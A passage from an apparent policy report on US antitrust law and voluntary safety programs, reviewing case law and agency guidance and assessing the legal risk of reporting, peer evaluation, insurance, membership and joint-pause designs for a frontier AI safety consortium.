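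The record since 2023 mostly supports the critics. Companies disclosed enough to earn only about half the available marks for commitments they had chosen to make, and they did worst on protecting their model weights, which is hardest for outsiders to check. The commitments still had some value. The joint evaluation found real faults, and published frameworks gave California something specific to enforce, so SB 53 was easier to write than it would have been without voluntary practices to build on.

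A weak accord could still do harm if it reduced demand for stricter rules, as modest voluntary programs did in the experiments described earlier. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord could reassure many of them even if its auditors never make a company change its plans.

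## Court decisions and agency letters on voluntary industry standards

American judges have applied Section 1 to industry associations for more than a century. Few of the cases concern safety programs, but many of the associations wrote standards, tested products, disciplined firms and exchanged data, as safety programs do. The associations usually won if they only gave advice, but often lost if their members acted together against a firm that ignored it.

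### When similar conduct becomes an agreement

Rivals can reach an unlawful agreement without speaking to one another. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). Interstate ran nearly all the first-run cinemas in six Texas cities and wanted protection from cheaper cinemas that showed the same films later. In July 1934 its manager wrote to eight distributors, which together supplied about 75 per cent of first-class feature films, and named all eight as recipients on each letter. The manager demanded that the distributors require later-run cinemas to charge at least 25 cents, when most charged 15 cents or less, and forbid them to show the films in double bills.

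The distributors largely complied with the proposal. The government had no direct proof that they had consulted one another, but the Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it alone accepted. The distributors also failed to call the executives who could have testified that they decided independently, and the Court weighed that failure heavily against them.

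Film distributors won a similar case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). The Crest, a modern cinema six miles from downtown Baltimore, asked each distributor separately for first-run films, and every one refused. The same companies had conspired over first runs elsewhere. But they argued that the Crest drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's, so an exclusive first run there would earn them less. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Court let the verdict stand. Jurors may infer an agreement from parallel conduct, but parallel conduct alone is not illegal. In the Texas case, a distributor had little reason to impose the new terms unless the others did too, whereas each distributor in Baltimore had a commercial reason to refuse regardless of what the others did.

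Few plaintiffs have direct proof of an agreement, so much depends on what they must allege before a court lets them demand a company's files. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a complaint must state enough facts, assumed to be true, to suggest that the companies made an agreement. Telephone subscribers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and stay out of one another's territories. The Court ruled against the subscribers because they described only parallel conduct, and each company had its own reasons to behave that way. It wanted weak claims to end early because the search for evidence can account for as much as 90 per cent of a lawsuit's cost, which pushes defendants to settle. The Court also refused to infer a conspiracy from membership of the same trade associations.

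Plaintiffs can still meet that standard. For example, the Second Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in New York, revived a suit that accused the major record companies of fixing the price of online music. The complaint described both similar prices and joint ventures between the companies.

A go-between can also turn separate decisions into an unlawful combination. In *United States v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1960), a drug company had announced that it would not supply shops that undercut its suggested prices, which was lawful as long as it acted alone. But it got full compliance by telling several retailers that a leading competitor would follow the policy if they did. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this went beyond announcing a policy. By the same reasoning, a consortium's staff could create an agreement by passing assurances between members.

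### When a recommended standard is lawful

An association can recommend a standard, and even reject a rival's product, as long as buyers remain free to disagree. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a company sued API for delaying approval of its new kind of sucker rod, which connects a pump deep in an oil well to the machinery above it. A federal appeals court ruled for API because an association does not violate Section 1 merely by failing to review a product favorably. The lack of approval made the rods harder to sell, but API had not made anyone follow its advice, and oil producers could still buy them.

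*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) came out differently because buyers had no such choice. The American Gas Association had twice refused its seal of approval to a new gas burner. The manufacturer claimed that the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, and that its competitors had influenced the tests. The association's members also included gas utilities, which allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so nobody would buy them. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had stated a valid claim of an unlawful boycott.

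A standard can also be unlawful because of how an association adopts it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wiring wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve the tubing in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Producers of steel tubing raised fears about toxic fumes from burning plastic. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, before tripling.

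The steel producer Allied had not broken the association's rules. It argued that the law protected its campaign because competitors may lobby a government together, even for a rule that hurts a rival. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members could have a financial interest in the result. The Court reasoned that the law tolerates joint standard-setting because shared standards can benefit buyers, but only if the procedures keep interested firms from biasing the result.

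A small committee can expose a large organisation to damages. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes the boiler code, which covers devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. The dominant manufacturer of these devices faced a new competitor, Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay. One of the manufacturer's executives, who was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee, helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The subcommittee's chairman, an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, wrote the reply, which suggested that such devices might be dangerous. The manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers.

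In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme. The Court reasoned that the two men had appeared to speak for the society, and that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse. This is a problem for any program that relies on experts from member firms, as INPO does, because the people who know most about a technology often work for companies that gain from a particular answer. An association therefore needs someone else to check their decisions.

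### When an association may exclude or discipline a firm

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teletype links to Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Texas. The links gave him fast access to prices and trades. He repeatedly asked for the reason, but the Exchange would not tell him. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that cutting the links in this way would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The Exchange's duty under federal securities law to regulate its members might have justified the order, but the Exchange could not rely on that duty because it had given Silver no notice or hearing.

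An association without such a legal duty can sometimes expel a firm with fewer procedural steps. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 a year. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule. A plaintiff would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

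The same kind of expulsion can therefore be lawful in one industry and unlawful in another. Losing a rebate is an inconvenience, but suspension from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could lead an insurer to cancel insurance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires. A court would examine such a suspension much more closely, although INPO could point out that its members compete with one another only to a limited extent and that the NRC is involved.

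Joint penalties against outsiders carry the most risk. In 1930 the U.S. Supreme Court condemned a system in which film distributors' credit committees set the terms on which a cinema's new owner could obtain films. The distributors had agreed to act together against buyers who refused those terms. In 1966 the Court applied the per se rule to General Motors and its Los Angeles dealers, who had jointly stopped some dealers from selling cars through discount stores. The dealers' associations had helped pay for undercover shoppers to check compliance. The Court treated this policing as part of the conspiracy and considered the participants' motives irrelevant.

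### Whether safety can justify a restraint

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had assumed that competition improves safety and quality as well as price. Under the rule of reason, a court may consider a restraint's effect on competition, but not whether competition itself is dangerous.

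The Court took the same approach in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to decide whether a treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that X-rays alone could mislead insurers into refusing proper care. The Court replied that insurers and patients were entitled to decide what information they wanted. The Court added that the FTC did not need a detailed study of the market, because it had evidence that the agreement had denied insurers something that competing dentists would have provided.

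These decisions create a problem for safety programs. Competition can improve safety when the customer is at risk and can judge the danger. But many voluntary programs address harm to outsiders, such as people living near a chemical plant, whom neither the company nor its customer has to consider. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that competition might occasionally have bad results but left it to Congress to make exceptions. It took much the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case against the governing body of American college sport.

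A safety program is easier to defend under antitrust law if it helps customers choose. For example, a reliable certificate lets a careful firm prove that its product is safer, which makes competition work better. *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), a case about a dentists' association that restricted its members' advertising about price and quality, supports this argument. The Supreme Court thought the restrictions might protect patients from claims they could not check, and ordered a fuller examination of their effects. A ban on selling uncertified products would be harder to defend because it takes the choice away from customers.

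An expert for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing safety against lost competition. The expert also worried that if safety can excuse a restraint, firms could ask for the same treatment for whatever social or economic goal is popular at the time.

### When exchanging information is unlawful

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1920s set the outer limits on sharing information through a trade association. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers sent their association a report of every sale, including the price and the buyer's name, and details of their production and stocks. The association circulated the figures and held regular meetings where its statistician urged members not to overproduce. The Court found an unlawful scheme to restrict output and raise prices. But in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers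 Association v. United States* (1925), it allowed 22 flooring manufacturers to share average costs and figures on past sales. Their association published its statistics, did not identify individual customers and held no discussions of future prices.

Later cases give more weight to the structure of the industry. Manufacturers of gypsum board telephoned one another to check what price a rival had offered a particular customer. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging prices is not always unlawful, but that exchanging current prices is especially dangerous and a legitimate purpose does not automatically excuse it. The danger is greatest when a few firms dominate an industry, since each can see who is cutting prices and respond.

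Exchanging information can violate Section 1 even if nobody has agreed to fix prices or pay. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of sharing detailed information about current and planned pay for professional staff. The companies met regularly to discuss the data, which their employees could not see. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed under the rule of reason, because the exchange itself might have held salaries down.

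Firms had clearer limits until 2023, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their policy statements for health care, which other industries also used. Under the statements, the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm accounted for more than 25 per cent of it.

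Current enforcement focuses on private data in pricing software. The Justice Department accused RealPage of using landlords' confidential records to recommend rents to their competitors. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the proposed settlement lets the software use public information and a landlord's own data, but not rivals' confidential data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026.

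A warning about a dangerous valve is very different from information about rents or salaries, and it doesn't help a company set its prices. But a detailed safety report could also reveal when a plant will reopen, how much it can produce or what a company intends to sell next. The people who run a safety exchange therefore have to separate information about the hazard from information about the company's business plans.

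### The smog-control case of 1969

The case most like a safety program that went wrong involved the American carmakers and never reached trial. In 1955 the carmakers agreed to work together on reducing pollution from cars and to share the resulting patents without charge, which they presented as a public service. In January 1969, after a grand jury investigation in Los Angeles, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since at least 1953 they had used their cooperation to avoid competing over pollution controls.

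According to the complaint, the companies agreed that none would advertise its progress ahead of the others or fit new equipment before an agreed date. They also allegedly evaluated outside inventors' patents together and insisted that any licence offered to one company be available to the rest on equally good terms. The government listed three occasions on which they had agreed to delay:

| Date | Alleged agreement |
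|---|---|
| 1961 | To keep a device that recycles fumes from the crankcase off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although it was ready for the 1962 models |
| 1962–1963 | To delay an improved version of the device, which California planned to require |
| 1964 | To tell California that exhaust controls would not be possible before the 1967 models |

In June 1964 California approved four exhaust devices made by independent companies, which meant new cars would need them from the 1966 model year. Within months, the carmakers announced they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all.

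The agreement to share patents may have removed a reason to do research, even though sharing patents can also speed research up. A carmaker that invented a cheap device would have had to give it to its rivals. Without the agreement, it could have sold the device to them or advertised cleaner cars. The invention could also have shown regulators that a stricter standard was practical. Every company would then have had to spend money to meet that standard, so they all had an interest in nobody inventing such a device too soon.

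The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in September 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree ended the patent-sharing agreement, banned the companies from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents to anyone without royalties. It also restricted their exchange of confidential research and their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Several cities and states objected, partly because plaintiffs in other lawsuits can't use a consent decree made before any testimony as ready-made proof. The judge approved the decree in October.

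Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true. But a later European case shows that technical cooperation can turn into this kind of collusion. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so for more than five years. All three admitted it, and BMW and Volkswagen paid a total of €875 million. Daimler wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel.

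Agreements to do more than the law requires can also lead to antitrust investigations. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted emission limits negotiated with California that were stricter than those the federal government was planning. The Justice Department investigated whether the companies had unlawfully agreed with one another, then closed the inquiry in early 2020 without taking action. No court ruled on the question, so the episode shows only that a public purpose and a state's support do not prevent an investigation.

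### Protection for joint research and standards bodies

Congress has reduced the risk for some joint work without exempting it. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of its founding agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, with interest and legal costs. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, this would reduce a year's damages from $720 million to $240 million.

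The act covers a wide range of research activities, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) points out that it excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes exchanges about prices, costs or marketing that aren't reasonably necessary for the research. For example, the act could cover a joint laboratory for pollution controls, but not an agreement about when to install them.

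In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to standards development organisations. To qualify, an organisation must follow procedures that are open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals. The protection also covers checking whether products comply with a standard, which matters for certification. It does not cover the companies that take part in the organisation, so members who secretly agreed to exclude a competitor could still face triple damages.

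Informal support from officials offers no comparable protection. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and argued that federal officials had known of the plan and encouraged it. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court held that price fixing is illegal per se, whatever problem it is meant to solve. A law in the 1930s had allowed exemptions, but only with formal approval under its terms, which the companies never obtained.

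### The insurance exemption and its limits

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. Insurers can therefore share claims data and draft common policy terms, which helps them price rare losses. But the exemption does not cover everything an insurer does. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had used a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover this peer review, because it did not spread risk, was not part of the contract between insurer and customer, and involved people outside the insurance industry. Peer evaluation of safety could fail the same test, even if an insurer used the results to set its prices.

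The act also makes an exception for boycotts, which the Supreme Court defined in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Four large insurers wanted the Insurance Services Office, which wrote the industry's standard liability policy, to reduce the policy's coverage, particularly for pollution. They allegedly persuaded reinsurers, which insure insurers, to pressure the office and competitors that preferred the broader terms.

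The Court distinguished a joint decision about terms from a boycott. Reinsurers that together refuse to cover pollution are agreeing on what they will sell, and the exemption can protect them. If they also refuse to reinsure an insurer's unrelated business until it drops pollution cover from its own policies, they are boycotting it. The Court found enough allegations of boycott to let much of the case proceed. It also allowed claims against London reinsurers because they could have obeyed both British and American law.

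Under this reasoning, insurers might be able to agree on a safety condition for one kind of policy, but not to withhold every other policy from a firm that rejected the condition. The exemption would not protect customers that agreed among themselves to limit their own products, even if their insurer had suggested doing so.

### Business review letters on security programs

Companies request a business review letter by sending the Justice Department the details of their plan and supporting documents. The department normally publishes its answer. At least two of these letters concern security programs.

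In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, proposed a program for sharing information about cyber and physical threats. The program's rules barred participants from discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The Justice Department concluded that these limits should prevent harm to competition, and said it did not intend to challenge the program. It gave a similar answer in 2014 to CyberPoint, a security company whose platform let businesses share reports of cyberattacks anonymously. That year the Justice Department and the FTC also issued a general statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

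Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some research shared between AI companies, but considers it uncertain enough to recommend an explicit one. The act also has an expiry date, so companies can rely on it only as long as Congress keeps extending it.

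The two letters are useful precedents for sharing warnings. Neither program sent inspectors into a competitor's premises, expelled firms or decided when anyone could sell a product, so the letters offer little guidance on stronger methods. A favourable letter can lose much of its value when the government changes. In 2015 the Justice Department declined to challenge a patent policy at IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards. In 2020, under a new administration, the department published a supplement warning that people had misread the letter and that parts of its analysis were out of date.

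Slow answers also make agency letters less useful for a danger that has just appeared. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, but ordinary requests take much longer. The law firm Pillsbury cites the agencies' joint statement as one of several that recognised the benefits of cooperation between competitors.

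### Agency guidelines after the 2024 withdrawal

For 24 years, companies could also consult the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a safety zone for groups with no more than 20 per cent of any affected market, although it did not cover per se violations. A separate safety zone covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. Both zones would have given little protection to a program that included most of an industry's leading firms, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse larger collaborations.

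The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The agencies argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and that their safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. ICLE argues that the main damage is hard to see because companies narrow or abandon projects on legal advice. The withdrawal did not change the law, because the guidelines never bound judges. The court decisions that companies must ultimately rely on still stand.

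Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. On February 23, 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked for public comment on new guidance, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FTC asked which topics the guidance should cover, such as data sharing and pricing algorithms, and accepted comments until April 24. ICLE recommended restoring the 20 per cent safety zone and adding a 25 per cent zone for research, as the European Union has. It also asked for favourable treatment of safety standards that remain open to all and do not discriminate.

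The revision was still under way in July, and in September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such work was a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

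## Which methods an AI consortium could use, and at what antitrust risk

Antitrust law makes it hard for a consortium to enforce its own rules. A program gets firms to comply by checking on them and penalising those that ignore the rules, but a plaintiff can use the same checks and penalties as evidence that the firms had an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes this problem for AI companies that want to jointly stop developing dangerous models. A joint pause would hold only if the companies committed to it, told one another about failures, verified that everyone had stopped and penalised defectors. Each of these steps would also help prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

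The problem is less serious for some methods, because a company can suffer for ignoring a rule without its rivals having agreed to punish it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a company without an insurance discount stopped complying because compliance cost $10 million a year and was worth only $7.6 million, assuming exposure would cost the company $12 million. If exposure cost $21 million, compliance would be worth $10.3 million and the company would comply. Customers might impose the extra $9 million loss by moving to other suppliers, without any new agreement among the consortium's members. If the members imposed the same loss by cutting the company off from shared data, it could sue them for a boycott.

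Antitrust risk also depends on what a rule covers. Under a rule about what to test or publish, each company can still decide for itself when to sell a model and at what price, but a rule about release dates takes away part of that freedom, however mild the penalty.

### Public reporting by each company

A consortium takes little antitrust risk if it publishes a common template for safety reports and lets each company decide whether to use it. The template could list the tests, who ran them, on which version of the model, and when the results will appear. It is still an agreement between rivals, but a court would normally judge it under the rule of reason, and it helps customers compare products. Because the pressure to improve comes from the customers, insurers and regulators who read the reports, it can grow without adding much legal risk.

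The risk is much higher if companies agree on what not to disclose. AI companies that promised one another not to advertise better safety scores would face an accusation like the one against the carmakers in the 1969 smog case.

Companies can also reveal too much about their future plans to rivals through their reports. A private notice in January that a model will go on sale in June, with a description of what it can do, would let competitors adjust their own launches and prices, while a statement in June that the model passed its tests in May would give them little they could use. Companies can avoid this risk by reporting on completed tests and publishing the results to everyone at once.

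Public statements create another risk when they depend on what rivals do. As Felstead recounts, the Anthropic Institute wrote in 2026 that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". That statement alone is not an agreement, but a rival could accept it as an offer, or a plaintiff could allege that one had. A company takes less risk if it promises not to release any model that fails a certain test, whatever its rivals do.

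### Peer evaluation by independent staff or by rivals

INPO's method is riskier in AI because the evaluators' employers would compete directly with the company being inspected. Suppose an engineer spends three weeks testing a rival's unreleased model and learns that it is good at legal work and will go on sale in June at half the current price. The engineer then returns to colleagues who are deciding what to charge law firms. Even if the engineer tells them nothing, a plaintiff can argue that the engineer's employer had the information and the opportunity to use it.

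In a lower-risk design, an outside laboratory or the consortium's own permanent staff would do the testing. They would report a model's faults to its developer and pass only general warnings to other companies, such as a description of a trick that defeats a common safeguard. These warnings would not include the model's abilities, price or release date. If the consortium notified the agencies under the joint research law, its members could also avoid triple damages.

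Independent evaluators may lack the specialised tests that OpenAI and Anthropic each used in their joint evaluation, but a consortium could collect such tests from its members and have independent staff run them. It could also borrow engineers from its members for a year or two, as INPO does, and bar them from work on products and prices for some months after they return. But no member's employee should have the final say on a competitor's result, because the mechanical engineers' society was held liable in *Hydrolevel* after volunteers used their positions in it to discredit a competitor's product.

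Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have left out unreleased models because they feared attracting regulators' attention. An independent evaluator could test such models with less legal risk.

An evaluation's force depends on who sees the results. An AI consortium could send serious findings to a company's directors, or to a regulator, without adding much antitrust risk. INPO has also made utilities that resist its advice explain themselves to other utilities' chief executives. In AI, that would be dangerous under antitrust law, because rivals would learn of a likely delay before customers did, and would learn of it while meeting together.

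### Insurance terms that insurers set or that rivals agree

A consortium can publish a safety standard and let each insurer decide how to reflect it in its own prices and conditions. An AI company that dislikes one insurer's terms can try another. Even if every insurer ends up charging more to companies that ignore the standard, the AI companies have agreed on nothing beyond the standard itself.

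A mutual is riskier because its customers run it. Suppose several AI companies form one, and a board of their executives decides to suspend the cover of any member that releases a model before it passes a certain test. The companies have in effect agreed on when each may sell, even though the rule is in form an insurance condition. The federal insurance exemption probably wouldn't protect them. If developers needed insurance and nobody else sold it, suspension could also force a company out of the market.

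Independent underwriters, who assess risks and set insurance terms, could reduce the antitrust risk. They would base the mutual's conditions on expected losses and keep each member's application confidential from the other members. They could also charge for a risk instead of forbidding it. For example, a member might pay an extra $3 million to insure an untested model, but it would still decide for itself whether to release the model.

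Companies must also avoid agreeing on prices as a way to fund safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two leading companies agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research. Courts would probably treat this as price fixing, which is illegal whatever the money is for. Members would break the same rule if they agreed to add a surcharge to customers' bills to recover their insurance premiums.

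Even compulsory insurance would add little to the AI companies' own antitrust risk as long as insurers competed and set their terms separately. Using insurance to put more pressure on companies to comply therefore brings much more legal risk only when rival AI companies control the insurance.

### Open membership or exclusion

The trade-off between effectiveness and antitrust risk is greatest for membership conditions. Companies fear expulsion only if membership is valuable to them, and the more valuable it is, the more expulsion resembles a boycott.

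The legally safer kind of consortium admits any developer that meets published criteria its staff can check, such as having run specified tests and hired an auditor. Before it expels a member, it gives its reasons and holds a hearing in front of people who don't compete with that member. The expelled company loses the right to display a certificate, but it can still pay for tests and receive warnings about dangerous flaws. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a court would probably find that the company had lost nothing it needed to compete.

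A consortium runs a much greater antitrust risk if its founders choose whom to admit and expulsion cuts a company off from shared attack data, testing laboratories or insurance. Vague admission criteria add to the risk, because the founders could use them to keep out a cheaper competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, announced that it would require members to have a strong commitment to safety, which is hard to check objectively. The risk from vague criteria grows as the information members exchange becomes more valuable.

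Costs can exclude companies as effectively as rules can. If every member must pay $5 million a year, most start-ups will stay out. If the fee were 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue would still pay $5 million, but a start-up with $20 million would pay $20,000.

Sharing warnings with everyone weakens one reason to join, so some companies will take the warnings and contribute nothing, which a consortium may have to accept. It can still rely on its certificate to attract members if large customers and insurers independently decide to ask for one. Members that supply computing power to other developers need to be especially careful. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed not to host models without the certificate, they would be doing what the gas utilities allegedly did in *Radiant Burners*.

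### The four methods compared

| Method | Where its force comes from | Main legal risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Customers, insurers and regulators who compare companies | Members agree to withhold results or signal their plans to one another | Publish completed tests to everyone at once |
| Peer evaluation | Expert findings that reach directors, insurers or a regulator | Rivals learn about unreleased products, or an interested evaluator harms a competitor | Independent staff run the tests and keep commercial details to themselves |
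| Links to insurance | The price and availability of cover | Rivals use policy terms to control one another's releases | Insurers or independent underwriters set the terms |
| Membership conditions | The loss of what membership provides | Members boycott an excluded company | Objective criteria, an appeal, and access to essential services for non-members |

### Delaying release until a model passes a test

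In the first example, the consortium's rule required only that an outside laboratory test each model. Suppose the five companies now want each model kept off sale until the laboratory confirms that the model can't seriously help someone build a biological weapon. In May one company's new model fails the test, and fixing it will take six weeks.

If the rule is only a published recommendation, the company can delay the release, or it can release the model with its biology functions switched off and explain why. Either way, the company decides on its own whether to follow the recommendation, so Section 1 does not apply. But it may have to convince a court that it decided alone. The court would ask whether the delay made business sense regardless of what rivals did, as the distributors' refusals did in the Baltimore cinema case.

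The earlier figures show why that could be difficult. The test was worth $10.6 million to the company and cost $10 million, or $15 million if rivals skipped it and took some of its sales. A company that waits despite that risk appears to be acting against its own interest, and a plaintiff would suggest that its rivals had promised to wait too. If ignoring the recommendation would add another $8 million to the company's expected damages in court, waiting is worth $18.6 million and makes sense whatever rivals do. The company should record such a reason before it hears what its rivals have decided. Companies that would delay only with assurance about their rivals therefore have the least protection.

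The consortium's staff must also not tell the company that the other four will wait if it does, because of *Parke, Davis*.

If the delay is a membership duty, the agreement is written in the consortium's rules and doesn't have to be inferred. The members would call the rule a safety standard that an independent laboratory applies equally to everyone, and point out that any member can resign. A plaintiff would reply that rivals have promised to keep finished products off the market. A court might apply the rule of reason, especially if expulsion does a member little harm, but it could treat the duty as a restriction on output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the members might not be able to justify the delay by citing the danger of biological weapons, because of *Professional Engineers*.

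The consortium could reduce this risk by withholding its certificate from a model that has not passed, but letting the developer decide whether to release it. Customers who want a certified model would wait for one. However, the rule would then do less for safety, since a terrorist would willingly use an uncertified model.

A mutual promise to pause goes further still. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version in 2023, and both of Felstead's works on pausing discuss it. When a model fails its tests, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too, and all of them resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. This covers a danger that several companies' models may share, which a rule covering only the failed model would miss.

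It also delays far more products. Suppose each of the five companies releases three models a year, each model has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and each failure takes six weeks to fix. The group can expect 1.5 failures a year. Together, the companies would lose nine weeks of sales a year if only the company with the failed model waits, and 45 weeks if all five wait each time and no two pauses overlap.

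Felstead concludes that a contract of this kind runs a considerable risk of being held illegal per se. The Supreme Court has said that agreements between rivals to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each company signs its own contract with the same auditor. When any model fails, the auditor tells all the companies to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a contract between the companies because the auditor is independent and applies objective tests. But one company's failure still stops its rivals' products. Each company would also know that the others had made the same commitment, as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew that all eight had received the same letter.

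The companies could ask the court to apply the rule of reason. Courts sometimes do so when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist. College football teams, for example, can't play one another without common rules. AI companies already sell models without agreeing on when to release them, so they would have to argue mainly that courts have little experience of their arrangement.

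### Buist v. Anthropic

The chatbot subscribers suing in *Buist v. Anthropic* (September 2026) ask the court to treat slower technical progress as a restriction on output, which would harm consumers even if nobody raised prices. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint contains no leaked emails or insider testimony, which price-fixing cases often depend on. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as the offer and his rivals' public replies as the acceptance. They also allege that the coordination began earlier. Huamani reports that in July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

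The plaintiffs use the companies' own remarks about antitrust law as evidence against them. Two days after Amodei's remark about a waiver, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that talks were already under way. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's remark proves the companies knew the risk and that their decision to continue proves intent. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a reason not to discuss their legal doubts in public, even though such discussion is one way regulators learn what companies are planning.

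The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies themselves endanger safety. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

The complaint alleges more than parallel conduct, which was not enough in *Twombly*. One company proposed coordination, three others responded favourably, and at least some of them were already talking privately. But an executive who agrees that AI is advancing too fast has not necessarily agreed to slow down, and the private talks may have dealt only with tests or cyberattacks. If the case reaches discovery, internal records could show whether the companies agreed to slow down.

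Harm may be harder to prove. The companies' alleged public agreement was six days old when the plaintiffs sued. An analysis by ChatGPT, which Hetzscholdt (2026) published as *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, identifies this as the weakest part of the case. To win damages, subscribers would have to show how much better the models would otherwise have been and what the difference was worth to them. An injunction is more realistic because a plaintiff can obtain one by showing a threatened loss.

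No court had ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. The case does not yet establish that a public call for a joint slowdown is unlawful, but it shows how quickly such a call can lead to a lawsuit.

### Whether government encouragement protects the companies

The White House accord gives the companies political support but probably little legal protection. Informal government encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), and the president's signature on the accord does not replace an exemption from Congress.

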